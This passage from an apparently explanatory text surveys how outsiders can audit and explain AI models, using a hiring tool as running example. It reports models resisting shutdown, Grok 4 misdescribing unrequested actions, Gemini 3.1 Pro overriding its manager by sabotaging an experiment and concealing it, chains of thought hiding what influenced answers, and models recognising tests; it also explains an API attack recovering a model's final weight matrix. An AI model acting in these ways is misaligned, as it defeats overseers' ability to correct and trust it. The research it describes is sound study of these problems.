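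Another objection comes from a commenter on the post who accepts the data but disputes that they are reassuring. Staying switched on helps with almost any task, so a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths is reasoning in the way that safety researchers fear. Nobody can list every unwanted action in a prompt, and a fix for shutdown resistance does not prevent the others. One of the investigators replied that the experiment provides evidence only that models resist shutdown for the sake of the current task, not that they have a general tendency to resist that persists across tasks. He thinks the worst outcomes are much easier to avoid if people can reliably set a model's priorities in each session. The disagreement depends on whether such control will last as models become more capable, which this experiment cannot settle.

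Palisade's researchers also raised a problem with the whole approach. There are so many possible prompts that a determined searcher can find one that produces or removes almost any behaviour. How much a striking result proves therefore depends partly on how hard somebody searched for it, which readers usually don't know.

### Automated exploration

Some researchers now use investigator agents, language models that question other models, to do this searching. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a free tool whose name stands for Parallel Exploration Tool for Risky Interactions. It works as follows:

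1. A person writes a seed instruction, a short description of the situation to explore. For the hiring tool, it might be "see whether the model hides a complaint about a candidate when a manager hints that it should".
2. An investigator agent, called the auditor, invents the details and plays everyone and everything except the model under test. It writes the other model's instructions, the manager's messages and the contents of any files.
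3. The conversation continues over many turns. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another approach.
4. A judging model reads the transcript and scores it for traits such as deceiving the user.
5. People read the transcripts that look most interesting.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) explains that researchers can switch off the backtracking in step 3 to make results easier to measure. Each audit in that paper ran for at most 30 auditor turns.

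Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tested each model with 181 seed instructions. Two auditor models each ran every instruction, producing 362 transcripts per tested model, and three judges from different companies scored them all. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did best. Grok 4 stood out for taking actions nobody had requested and then misdescribing them when asked. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many seed instructions give a model the opportunity to misbehave. Readers might also be wary of the ranking because Anthropic was testing its own models. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit, to make the results more credible.

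In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used Petri to look for specific failures in newer models. In one invented scenario, a research agent objects to an experiment on an AI model, and its manager overrules it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 out of 20 runs and concealed this in 11. In one run, it replaced a file of numbers with zeros, so the experiment had no effect, and reported that everything had gone well. It admitted the change only when the manager asked pointed questions. Most of the other models also interfered in some runs, but they told the team, except in one run where Kimi K2.6 concealed it.

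Twenty runs are enough to establish that a behaviour recurs, but not to estimate its rate precisely. For 11 failures out of 20, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 34% to 74%, and a model with no failures could still have a failure rate of about 14%. The researchers had also refined this scenario mainly by testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. They warn that a low rate for another model may mean only that nobody found a version of the scenario in which it would fail.

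Automated agents can find behaviour that nobody predicted within a situation, but people still choose most of the situations. An agent's findings show what the model does. To learn why, researchers have to vary the scenario, as Rajamanoharan and Nanda did with the shutdown task. Researchers can use test models to measure how often agents uncover a hidden behaviour, which depends partly on the agents' tools.

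### What an image classifier responds to

An automated search can start with even less guidance when the model under test sorts images. Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *UNBOX*, describe a method that finds words for whatever makes a classifier choose a given category, without access to its weights or training images. It begins with the prompt "a picture of a random object" and repeats these steps:

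1. An image generator draws a picture from the prompt.
2. The classifier returns the probability that the picture belongs to the category.
3. A simple rule turns the probability into advice, according to whether it has risen or fallen and how far it still has to go.
4. One language model suggests a change to the prompt, and another rewrites it.

The method also tests individual words from successful prompts and keeps the five that score highest. It stops once ten pictures in a row fall in the category, or after 1,000 steps. Because it needs the classifier's probabilities, it is a grey-box method under the stricter definition, although Carnemolla and colleagues call it black-box.

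The researchers tested UNBOX on two open classifiers, scoring how closely the five words matched the category's name. Random words scored 0.03. On ResNet50, UNBOX scored 0.64, between two methods that use the weights and a set of photographs, which scored 0.77 and 0.60. On ViT-B/16, a newer type of network, UNBOX scored 0.49 and the other two scored 0.27 and 0.40. UNBOX did less well when the researchers used the words to pick out photographs of the category. One of the other two methods beat it on both networks, though both methods had already used those photographs to find their words.

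The first score is an imperfect measure of success, because a correct description of a flawed classifier will not match the category's name. ResNet50 often recognised "snorkel" by water and waves, and ViT-B/16 recognised "space bar" from scenes of people typing. These findings are more useful than a high score because they predict mistakes that anyone can test for with new pictures.

UNBOX can find only what the image generator can draw and a language model can describe. It failed on howler monkeys, apparently because the classifier relied on subtle textures among dense leaves. It is also slow, taking about four hours per category on two high-end processors (1,000 steps at 15 seconds each).

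### Models that recognise the test

Behavioural evidence is misleading if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In the shutdown experiments, 33% of Gemini's non-compliant runs without advance notice, and 89% of those with it, included speculation in the chain of thought about whether the warning was part of a puzzle. In those runs, the model may have disabled the shutdown because it interpreted the test as requiring this.

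Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what the requests were for. When four identical applications differed only in the applicants' names, the models chose "fairness test" from a list of options every time, and said something similar in their own words 89% of the time. They also ranked the four applicants equal every time. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so they may have ranked the applicants equal because they were equally good, not to hide a preference.

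It is also difficult to measure whether models recognise a fairness test. The researchers disguised other racial comparisons by varying the quality of the applications. When given a list of options, the models identified 70% of these comparisons as fairness tests, but they also identified 74% of a control set that contained no racial comparison. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias only 2% of the time, so the list had suggested the answer.

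A tester without the weights can try to make the test more realistic. Anthropic added a check that has the auditor rewrite implausible messages before sending them, and revised the seed instructions by hand. Together, these changes cut Claude models' mentions of being tested by a median of 47%. They also led some models to take fewer unrequested actions, which someone looking only at the scores might have mistaken for better behaviour. The transcripts suggest that these models had missed opportunities for misconduct that were now less obvious.

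A more direct approach is to start from real work rather than invented scenarios. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an auditor continues, for several turns, ordinary coding sessions that people have made public.

None of these methods can show that a model has not recognised a test, because it may recognise the test without mentioning it. Researchers with access to the weights can also try to suppress this recognition by editing the model's activations.

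### Changes of version

An experiment's results apply to the model that produced them, and a provider can replace the model behind an API without changing its name. If this happens during the experiment, sending the versions of each application in random order keeps the comparison fair, but the result is an average over two models and may not describe either. The company can guard against this by recording any version number the API returns and resubmitting a fixed set of applications at intervals. If the model's verdicts on them change, the provider may have replaced the model, although an outsider may find it hard to prove this.

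Differences between OpenAI's named models suggest how much this could matter. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured White-sounding names by 2.12 points, GPT-4o mini favoured Black-sounding names by 0.61, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear preference. If the company had adjusted its decisions to offset GPT-3.5 Turbo's preference and then switched to GPT-4o mini, the adjustment would have widened the gap in favour of Black-sounding names.

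## Asking the model to explain itself

The company could ask the hiring tool why it rejected the applicant instead of running experiments. A model's own words can serve as evidence in three ways. The company can ask for a reason after the decision. It can tell the model to reason in writing before the decision, which produces a chain of thought. Or it can ask the model a list of follow-up questions and treat the replies as data, without assuming that any of them is true.

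A reason the model writes after the verdict cannot have caused the verdict. The model produces it by continuing the text so far, which contains the application, the word "reject" and the question. A different model could continue the same text with an equally plausible reason. A chain of thought can affect the verdict, because the model computes each new word from everything before it, including its own reasoning. That makes it a better candidate for an explanation, but asking for one also changes the system under study. In the affordable-housing experiment, asking for a rationale first changed at least a fifth of the models' choices, so the company cannot turn reasoning on today to explain verdicts the model gave without it last month.

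Many researchers treat the chain of thought as an explanation anyway. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers that use chains of thought. In 21.7% of them, a central claim depended on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers). Barez and colleagues accept that chains of thought are useful for communication and monitoring, but argue that nobody should rely on one as an explanation without further checks.

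### Planting a hint

A tester can check without the weights whether an explanation leaves out something that mattered:

1. Ask the model a question and record the answer.
2. Ask again, with a hint that points to a different answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the answer changes to the one the hint suggests.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases mention the hint.

For the hiring tool, the hint could be a recruiter's note reading "I don't think she's right for us". If adding the note turns 200 invitations into rejections and 50 of the explanations mention it, the acknowledgement rate is 25%. The tester should also resubmit the applications without the note, because some verdicts will change by chance and an explanation need not mention a note that had no effect.

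Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. They gave models multiple-choice questions after a set of examples in which the correct answer was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often chose that position for the new question, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave detailed reasons for whichever answer the model had picked.

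Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers used six types of hint, including a user's suggestion, a visual pattern and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026). Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so looking long and careful is no sign that a chain of thought is complete. When reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, taught models to exploit the hints, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

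Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using the same six types of hint and 498 questions. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged a user's suggestion 53.9% of the time, but acknowledged a hint that appealed to consistency only 35.5% of the time.

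These rates depend on who or what judges whether a text acknowledges a hint. When Young classified the same 10,276 cases with three different methods, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For user suggestions, two of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point gap between two studies may therefore reflect their graders rather than their models. Grading can't fully explain the gap between 39.7% and 89.9%, because it is too large and Young graded both models the same way.

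### Hints that arrive through tools

In practice, the recruiter's opinion might reach the hiring tool through a search of company messages rather than a note on the application. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether the route makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, questions people disagree on, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Each prompt also contained a cue about the user's preferences, for example that the user was conservative.

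The cue was either a plain summary of the user's preference or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer the preference. It appeared either in the user's message or in the output of a tool. The researchers kept only cases in which the same model took no side without the cue. They then checked whether the answer took the user's side, and whether the model stated in its chain of thought a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter standard than Young's, because mentioning the preference is not enough.

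All 15 models stated the decision less often when they had to infer the preference, and less often when the cue came from a tool. Averaged over both forms of cue, the difference between user messages and tools ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Coincidence may explain some of these differences, because a model that ignored the cue would still match it some of the time and would then have no decision to report. Between 43% and 58% of answers matched the cue, depending on the condition. Coincidences would make up a larger share of the matches where models used the cue less, and matches were least common for raw material from a tool.

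Asking models to be more open did not reliably help. Gema and colleagues told the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source and say how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the gap in unstated tailoring between cues from tools and cues in the user's message on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because unstated tailoring became more common for cues in the user's message. Telling the models that a monitoring system would read their reasoning changed the gap by at most seven percentage points.

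### What a missing hint proves

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Suppose the recruiter's note makes the hiring tool examine the application more critically, and the tool then rejects it because of the employment gap. An explanation that names only the gap is incomplete, but the gap may really have contributed to the decision.

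Barez and colleagues require a faithful explanation to include every critical cause, so they count the omission as a failure, though they accept that hint tests can overstate how often explanations are unfaithful. The disagreement matters less to someone with query access, who can test the stated reason as well as the hint. The company can leave the note in place, fill the gap and resubmit the application. If the tool still rejects it, the gap was not needed for the verdict. If the tool invites the applicant, the rejection depended on both the note and the gap, and the explanation mentioned only the gap.

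A high acknowledgement rate covers only the hints that the tester chose and knew to look for. A model might mention recruiters' notes every time but never mention a preference for certain universities that nobody thought to plant. The rate can also vary widely with the type of hint. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

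### Steps the answer does not need

Another approach is to edit the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut chains short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased them. The answer depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others. Such edits usually require prefill, which means writing the start of the model's reply and having the model continue from there, and not every provider allows it.

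A reader can sometimes spot a mismatch between the reasoning and the answer without editing anything. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model miscalculates the longest side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 in the next step without comment, so the 13 did not come from the written calculation.

*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) measured how often individual reasoning steps were necessary to the answer in 16 models. For general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of steps were necessary. For Claude Opus, the figure was 15% or less on all six tasks, although it got 86% to 96% of the answers right. Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason had higher figures. On school-level maths problems, 54% of steps were necessary for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88% for o4-mini.

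The paper calls reasoning with few necessary steps "decorative", which is a stronger claim than its measurement supports. A step can be unnecessary because the model can solve an easy problem without writing anything down, or because a later step repeats the same information. An unnecessary step might still correctly describe how the model reached the answer. But when few steps are necessary, we can't assume that the answer came from the written reasoning just because the reasoning came first.

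A coherent chain of thought can also pass all of these tests while describing the wrong process. For example, one model adds numbers one way but describes a different method, which researchers discovered only by examining its internals.

### Predicting the next answer

An explanation should also help people predict what the model will do with other inputs. Suppose the hiring tool's explanation for rejecting the applicant is that the post requires a professional licence. A reader would then expect an otherwise identical applicant with a licence to get an invitation, and the company can test this by submitting such an application.

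*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests whether a model's explanation helps people predict what the model would do with other inputs, a property it calls counterfactual simulatability. A person reads an input, the model's output and its explanation, then infers what the model would do with a changed input, or abstains if the explanation gives no basis for an inference. For example, "The candidate was not a good fit" is hard to refute but supports almost no predictions. The paper scores explanations on generality, which is how much they reveal about the model's reasoning on inputs it has not yet seen, and on precision, which is how often the person's inferences match what the model does.

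When most verdicts are the same, precision alone can make an explanation look better than it is, just as overall fidelity can for a surrogate. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) deals with this by having the predictor answer twice, first after seeing the original input, the model's answer and the changed input, and then after also seeing the explanation. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the explanation adds ten percentage points, but if it stays at 80%, the explanation doesn't help prediction, however sensible it sounds. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a two-phase experiment of this kind with both people and language models as predictors.

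Gema and colleagues made a similar comparison, with and without the chain of thought, but their reader had to detect a cause instead of predicting an answer. They had GPT-5.6 Luna read conversations and score how far each answer had been tailored to the user's preferences. They measured its success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen tailored answer scores higher than a randomly chosen untailored one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Luna detected the tailoring mostly from the answers themselves. Its AUROC with the chain of thought was between 0.71 and 0.73. The chain of thought added only 0.01 to 0.02 when the cue was in the user's message, and no detectable amount when the cue came from a tool. GPT-4o mini, a much weaker reader, gained 0.02 to 0.03 from the chain of thought in every condition.

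Simulatability tests whether an explanation conveys a rule that predicts the model's verdicts, not whether it describes the process behind them.

### Reasoning that customers cannot read

Most of these tests need the chain of thought itself, which closed providers may not supply. According to *Thinking*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation, customers never receive the raw text. They can get either a summary written by a different model or no text at all, which is the default for Claude Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's other recent models. Customers pay for all the reasoning either way. Asking the model to repeat its reasoning in the answer may not work, because several of these models may refuse.

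Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models return summaries, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) from AWS, the Amazon cloud service that sells access to Claude. Outsiders therefore cannot get a number for a current Claude model that is comparable to the 25% measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

When a summary of a model's reasoning leaves something out, an outsider who sees only the summary cannot tell whether the reasoning left it out too. Suppose the reasoning mentions the recruiter's note 80% of the time, and the summariser keeps 70% of those mentions. The summaries will then mention the note only 56% of the time. A mention in a summary is better evidence of what the reasoning contained than an omission is, because the summariser would have to invent any mention that wasn't in the reasoning.

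Reading only the final answer is worse still. In a keyword search of his results, Young found signs of acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only about 28.6% of the answers that followed. He concludes that models recognise the influence of hints and systematically suppress it in their answers. A keyword search cannot establish that, because a keyword can appear without acknowledging any influence, and answers may contain fewer keywords because they are shorter. Whatever the reason, a customer who receives only the answer will usually see no sign that a hint influenced it.

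Hidden reasoning also explains why the newest independent measurements come from open-weight models, whose full reasoning researchers can read. For closed models, much of the evidence comes from the providers. Anthropic states that the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 is "a good reflection of its subsequent behavior", but outsiders who see only summaries of that reasoning cannot check this directly. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

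### Whether models have inside knowledge

Asking a model about itself would be more useful if the model had information about its own workings that an outside observer lacked. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger. A person knows she is hungry without watching her own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it.

Researchers disagree about what would count as introspection in a language model. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) proposes a lightweight definition, under which a model's report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links that state to the report. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, think this definition is too easy to satisfy. They also require the process to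 be more reliable than any that a third party could use with no more computation.

Temperature shows why the stricter requirement matters. A model at a high temperature chooses words more randomly, so it may write an odd sentence, read it back and correctly report that its temperature is high. The lightweight definition could count this as introspection, because the temperature caused the report through the sentence. But anyone could have worked out the temperature from the sentence, and Song and colleagues found that models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's.

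Other experiments have had mixed results. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a study, first released in 2024, in which Binder and colleagues trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations. They trained a second model to make the same predictions using data about the first model's behaviour. The first model was more accurate, which suggests that it had information the data did not contain. In a separate study, Song and colleagues asked models to make judgements, such as whether a sentence was grammatical, and compared these with the probabilities the models gave to the sentences. A model's judgements tracked its own probabilities no better than those of other models.

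In 2025, Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used a more direct method called concept injection. The experimenter takes the pattern of activations that normally accompanies a concept, adds it to the model's activations, and asks the model whether it notices anything. Because the experimenter chose the concept, they can check the model's answer against it. The Claude models in the study sometimes named the concept, but not reliably. Only someone who can alter the activations can run this experiment, so customers cannot use it to find out whether a closed model's reports are trustworthy.

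A later benchmark gave a more positive result. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models have privileged access to their own policies, meaning their tendencies to respond in particular ways. This ability did not transfer easily between tasks or models.

These findings may be compatible, because the experiments measured different things. The positive results from Binder and colleagues and from the benchmark concern what a model would do, and the negative ones concern a setting or a set of probabilities inside it. A model could predict its own verdict by running much of the computation that produces it, which no outsider's model can do in quite the same way, and still have no information about why that computation leads to a rejection. This limits what the company gains from asking, since it can learn what the tool would do with an application by submitting it, which takes about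 as much effort as asking for a prediction. The reason for the verdict is harder to get, and none of these experiments shows that models can report it reliably.

### Follow-up answers as raw data

A model's statements about itself can be useful even if they are false, provided that they vary in step with something the user wants to know. Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, used this idea to predict when a model's answer is wrong. Their method, QueRE, has four steps:

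1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask about 50 yes-or-no follow-up questions, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" and "Are your responses free from bias?"
3. For each one, record the probability that the model gives to "yes" as opposed to "no".
4. Feed these probabilities into a linear classifier, which multiplies each one by a weight and adds up the results to predict whether the answer is correct.

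The classifier learns its weights from questions whose correct answers are known. If "yes" to the question about bias tends to accompany wrong answers, the classifier counts it as a sign of error, whatever the words mean. The full method also uses the model's stated confidence before and after it answers and, on multiple-choice questions, the probabilities of the possible answers.

This method is grey-box under the stricter definition because it reads probabilities. Where an API returns only text, a user can ask each follow-up question several times and count the yes answers. In a test with GPT-3.5, this lowered the AUROC by less than 0.02. However, asking 50 follow-up questions ten times each takes 500 queries for every answer checked.

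The researchers compared QueRE with a linear classifier that reads the model's hidden state, meaning its activations at the last word of the text. The table gives both methods' AUROC scores for predicting whether two Llama 3 models had answered correctly.

| Task | QueRE, 8B | Hidden state, 8B | QueRE, 70B | Hidden state, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions (Natural Questions) | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.71 |
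| Reading comprehension (SQuAD) | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Spotting false statements (HaluEval) | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Common sense (CS QA) | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Common sense (WinoGrande) | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Hate speech (DHate) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

With a third Llama model of 3 billion parameters included, QueRE scored higher in 12 of the 21 comparisons. Its largest wins were on open-ended questions, and its largest losses were on hate speech, where the hidden state of the 70-billion-parameter model predicted errors perfectly.

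These wins show that one simple way of reading the internals can miss information that well-chosen queries reveal. They do not show that outsiders know more than people with the weights, who can ask the same 50 questions. The hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a classifier can easily learn patterns that hold only in its training examples. When the researchers trained both classifiers on SQuAD and tested them on Natural Questions, using the 70-billion-parameter model, QueRE scored 0.90 and the hidden-state classifier scored 0.49, about the same as guessing.

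QueRE was less impressive on models that are actually closed. On Natural Questions it scored 0.68 for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, slightly worse than methods that repeat the same question and measure how much the answers vary. It beat those methods on maths and programming problems, where it scored between 0.68 and 0.79. All the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, several generations behind current ones, so the scores may not carry over.

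The same readings can be used to identify a model. Sam and colleagues trained a classifier on them to distinguish GPT-4o mini from three other models, and it reached an AUROC of 0.998. If the company saves the tool's replies to a fixed set of follow-up questions, it could use this approach to check whether the provider has replaced the model. The readings can also be used to detect hidden instructions to sabotage the work. For GPT-4o mini, detection was 93% accurate for a system prompt that told the model to answer questions incorrectly, and 100% accurate for one that told it to put bugs in its code. A harmless instruction to be helpful and cautious left the readings almost unchanged.

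None of this explains an answer, and Sam and colleagues do not claim that it does. They treat the follow-up replies as abstract inputs to a predictor. When they replaced the follow-up questions with unrelated text, the model's responses still helped predict whether its answers were right, though usually less well. The hiring company could train QueRE on past verdicts that recruiters have checked and use it to pick out doubtful rejections for a second look. If it flagged the applicant's rejection, she would have grounds to ask for a review but still would not know what had counted against her.

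## What token probabilities, activations and weights add

A provider can give outsiders more than text without sharing its model's weights. The smallest addition is token probabilities, usually for each word the model wrote and a few alternatives. Seeing gradients and activations, or changing the activations while the model runs, requires much deeper access.

### Token probabilities

If the hiring tool returns only text, the company has to submit an application many times to learn how likely the tool is to reject it. Detecting a change from 50% to 52% would take about 9,800 runs of each version. If the API returns probabilities, two queries may be enough.

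Probabilities also show effects too small to change the verdict. Suppose filling the employment gap lowers the probability of "reject" from 99.9% to 99%. The tool would reject both versions almost every time, but the odds of rejection have dropped from 999:1 to 99:1. The company can therefore see how close a decision was and which facts influenced it, even if no single change would have reversed it.

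But one query is not always enough. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) found in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* that OpenAI's API could return different probabilities for the same query. Models that reason before answering cause a bigger problem, because the probability of the final word depends on the reasoning the model has just written. If the reasoning ends with "I would turn this candidate down", the probability of "reject" will be near 100%, even if the decision was close. The company would have to average the probability over many runs, each with new reasoning.

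Access to probabilities varies by provider, so Chlenski and colleagues had to leave the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their proxy experiments. Customers may also have little control over how the model samples words from those probabilities. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 always reasons before answering, and Anthropic tells customers to leave out temperature and two other sampling settings.

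### What probabilities reveal about the weights

Token probabilities also contain some information about the weights. A language model's computation ends with a list of d numbers, its final activations, where d is the model's hidden width. The model multiplies this list, h, by a matrix W that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

z = W × h

The result, z, is a list of scores called logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A fixed formula converts the logits into probabilities. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. For example, a model might compute 100,000 logits from 4,096 final activations.

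A model computes its token scores by multiplying its final activation by a weight matrix W, so its width (the number of values in that activation) limits which lists of scores are possible. Suppose a model has three tokens, a width of one, and W = (1, 2, −1). A final activation of 2 gives the scores (2, 4, −2), and a final activation of 3 gives (3, 6, −3). Every possible output lies on one line, so an outsider who plots a few of them can tell that the width is one. In general, the outputs of a model with width d span at most d dimensions, so an outsider can find the width by collecting outputs until every new one is a weighted sum of those already collected.

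Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) applied this argument to real models in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Rounding errors make every output slightly independent of the others, so the researchers measured how much the outputs varied in each direction and looked for a sharp drop in variation. They estimated a width of 2,047 for Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048. Their estimate for GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768, was 757 because the model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

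OpenAI's API did not return a score for every token, so the researchers had to reconstruct them. The API returned log-probabilities for the five likeliest tokens and let customers add a number, called a bias, to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers used a large bias to push four tokens at a time into the top five, alongside the token that was already the likeliest. If y is a token's log-probability after this change and B is the bias, then

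original score of pushed token − original score of likeliest token = y(pushed) − y(likeliest) − B.

By repeating this for the whole vocabulary, they recovered every score relative to the likeliest token's, which is all that the probabilities depend on.

With OpenAI's permission, Carlini and colleagues recovered the whole final matrix of two older models, ada (width 1,024) and babbage (width 2,048), for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI confirmed but asked them not to publish. They estimated that recovering that model's final matrix would cost $2,000 to $8,000, depending on the version. Finlayson and colleagues, who developed a similar method at the same time, estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

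OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Withholding log-probabilities does not fully prevent it, because an attacker who can still set biases can adjust them until the model's chosen word changes, then work out the scores from those adjustments. Carlini and colleagues also warn that unrestricted control over temperature could leak scores.

The recovered matrix shows how the hiring tool turns its final activations into scores for "reject" and "invite", but it does not explain any verdict, because the steps from the employment gap to those activations take place in earlier layers. An outsider with the matrix could work backwards from the scores to the final activations, but this would only restate the same output. The outsider could not recover the activations' original coordinates, because a model that mixed its final activations differently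 and compensated in W would give the same outputs. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers, whose calculations are not linear.

The outputs are more useful for detecting whether a provider has replaced its model. Finlayson and colleagues propose using the space that the outputs occupy as the model's signature. A new hidden instruction changes h but not W, so the outputs change but stay in the same space. If retraining changes W, the space usually changes too. The company could therefore distinguish some changes to the model from changes to its instructions, though it would miss retraining that changes only the earlier layers.

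### Gradients

Someone with the weights can calculate attributions for every part of an input at once, instead of removing one part at a time. The model runs normally, and then a backward pass works from the output towards the input, calculating the gradient for each number. The simplest gradient attribution for input i is

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

where f is the model's output, xᵢ the actual input, x′ᵢ its baseline value, and ∂f/∂xᵢ the gradient. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, so a word's attribution is the sum over its list. Leave-one-out would need a hundred extra runs for a hundred sentences, whereas the gradients take a single backward pass, which usually costs about as much as a few runs.

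Gradients describe small changes, which can be misleading when a model responds to large ones. Let a be 1 if the applicant has an employment gap and b be 1 if they lack a licence, and suppose that two hiring tools treat values between 0 and 1 smoothly. An applicant with both problems would get these attributions:

| Tool | Output | Simple gradient, each problem | Integrated Gradients, each problem |
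|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects for "A or B" | a + b − ab | 0 | 1/2 |
| Rejects for "A and B" | ab | 1 | 1/2 |

The simple gradient gives the same attributions as leave-one-out, including the misleading zeros for the "or" tool. Integrated Gradients replaces the gradient in the formula with its average along a straight line from the baseline to the input. In this example it gives the same attributions as Shapley values, so its attributions do not distinguish the two tools.

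Gradients with respect to the inputs therefore mostly save time. But a backward pass also computes how sensitive the output is to every activation inside the model, which researchers can't learn from any single query. They use these sensitivities to choose which of the many millions of activations to examine.

### Reading activations

Activations can show what information the model has at an intermediate step. Three common methods read them in different ways.

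| Method | Input | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations from many examples, each with a label | Fit weights w and a constant c so that w · h + c separates the labels | A score for how likely a new activation is to have the label |
| Logit lens | An activation from an intermediate layer | Multiply it by the final matrix W, as if no layers remained | A ranked list of words |
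| Sparse autoencoder | An activation | Rewrite it as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary | A short list of active patterns, called features, and their strengths |

The company could train a probe on the hiring tool's activations to find out whether the tool infers applicants' sex from CVs that do not state it. If the probe correctly predicts the sex of new applicants, the activations contain that information. This does not show that the tool uses it, since a model may represent facts that do not affect its verdict. The probe may also have learned something that correlates with sex in the training examples, such as playing a particular sport.

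The logit lens needs no training, but it assumes that every layer represents words in the same way as the final layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) finds that the lens works reasonably well in late layers and badly in early ones. A variant called the tuned lens learns a separate translation for each layer to match the model's final output. The paper also finds that this variant tends to show the final answer early instead of the intermediate steps.

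A sparse autoencoder can reveal concepts that nobody thought to look for. Researchers need one because individual neurons often respond to several unrelated things. The autoencoder converts an activation h into feature strengths s and then tries to rebuild h from them. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the strengths in s)

where the first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding and the second penalises using many features. A larger λ produces shorter lists but less accurate rebuilding.

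The features have no names, so people or language models read texts that activate a feature and suggest a label, such as "gaps in employment". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) calls its own brief labels "very rough interpretations". A feature that responds to employment gaps might also respond to missing pages in a document, and the label would then mislead the company about what the tool had detected.

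### Changing activations

To find out whether the model uses information, researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes. One way to do this is activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs:

1. Run the hiring tool on an application with no gap and record the log-odds of "reject".
2. Run it on the same application with a gap, and save the activations.
3. Run the first application again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the second.
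4. Measure how far the log-odds move towards the result with the gap.

Suppose the log-odds of rejection are −2 without the gap and +2 with it, or probabilities of about 12% and 88%. If patching one activation raises the log-odds from −2 to +1, the patch accounts for (1 − (−2)) / (2 − (−2)), or 75%, of the difference.

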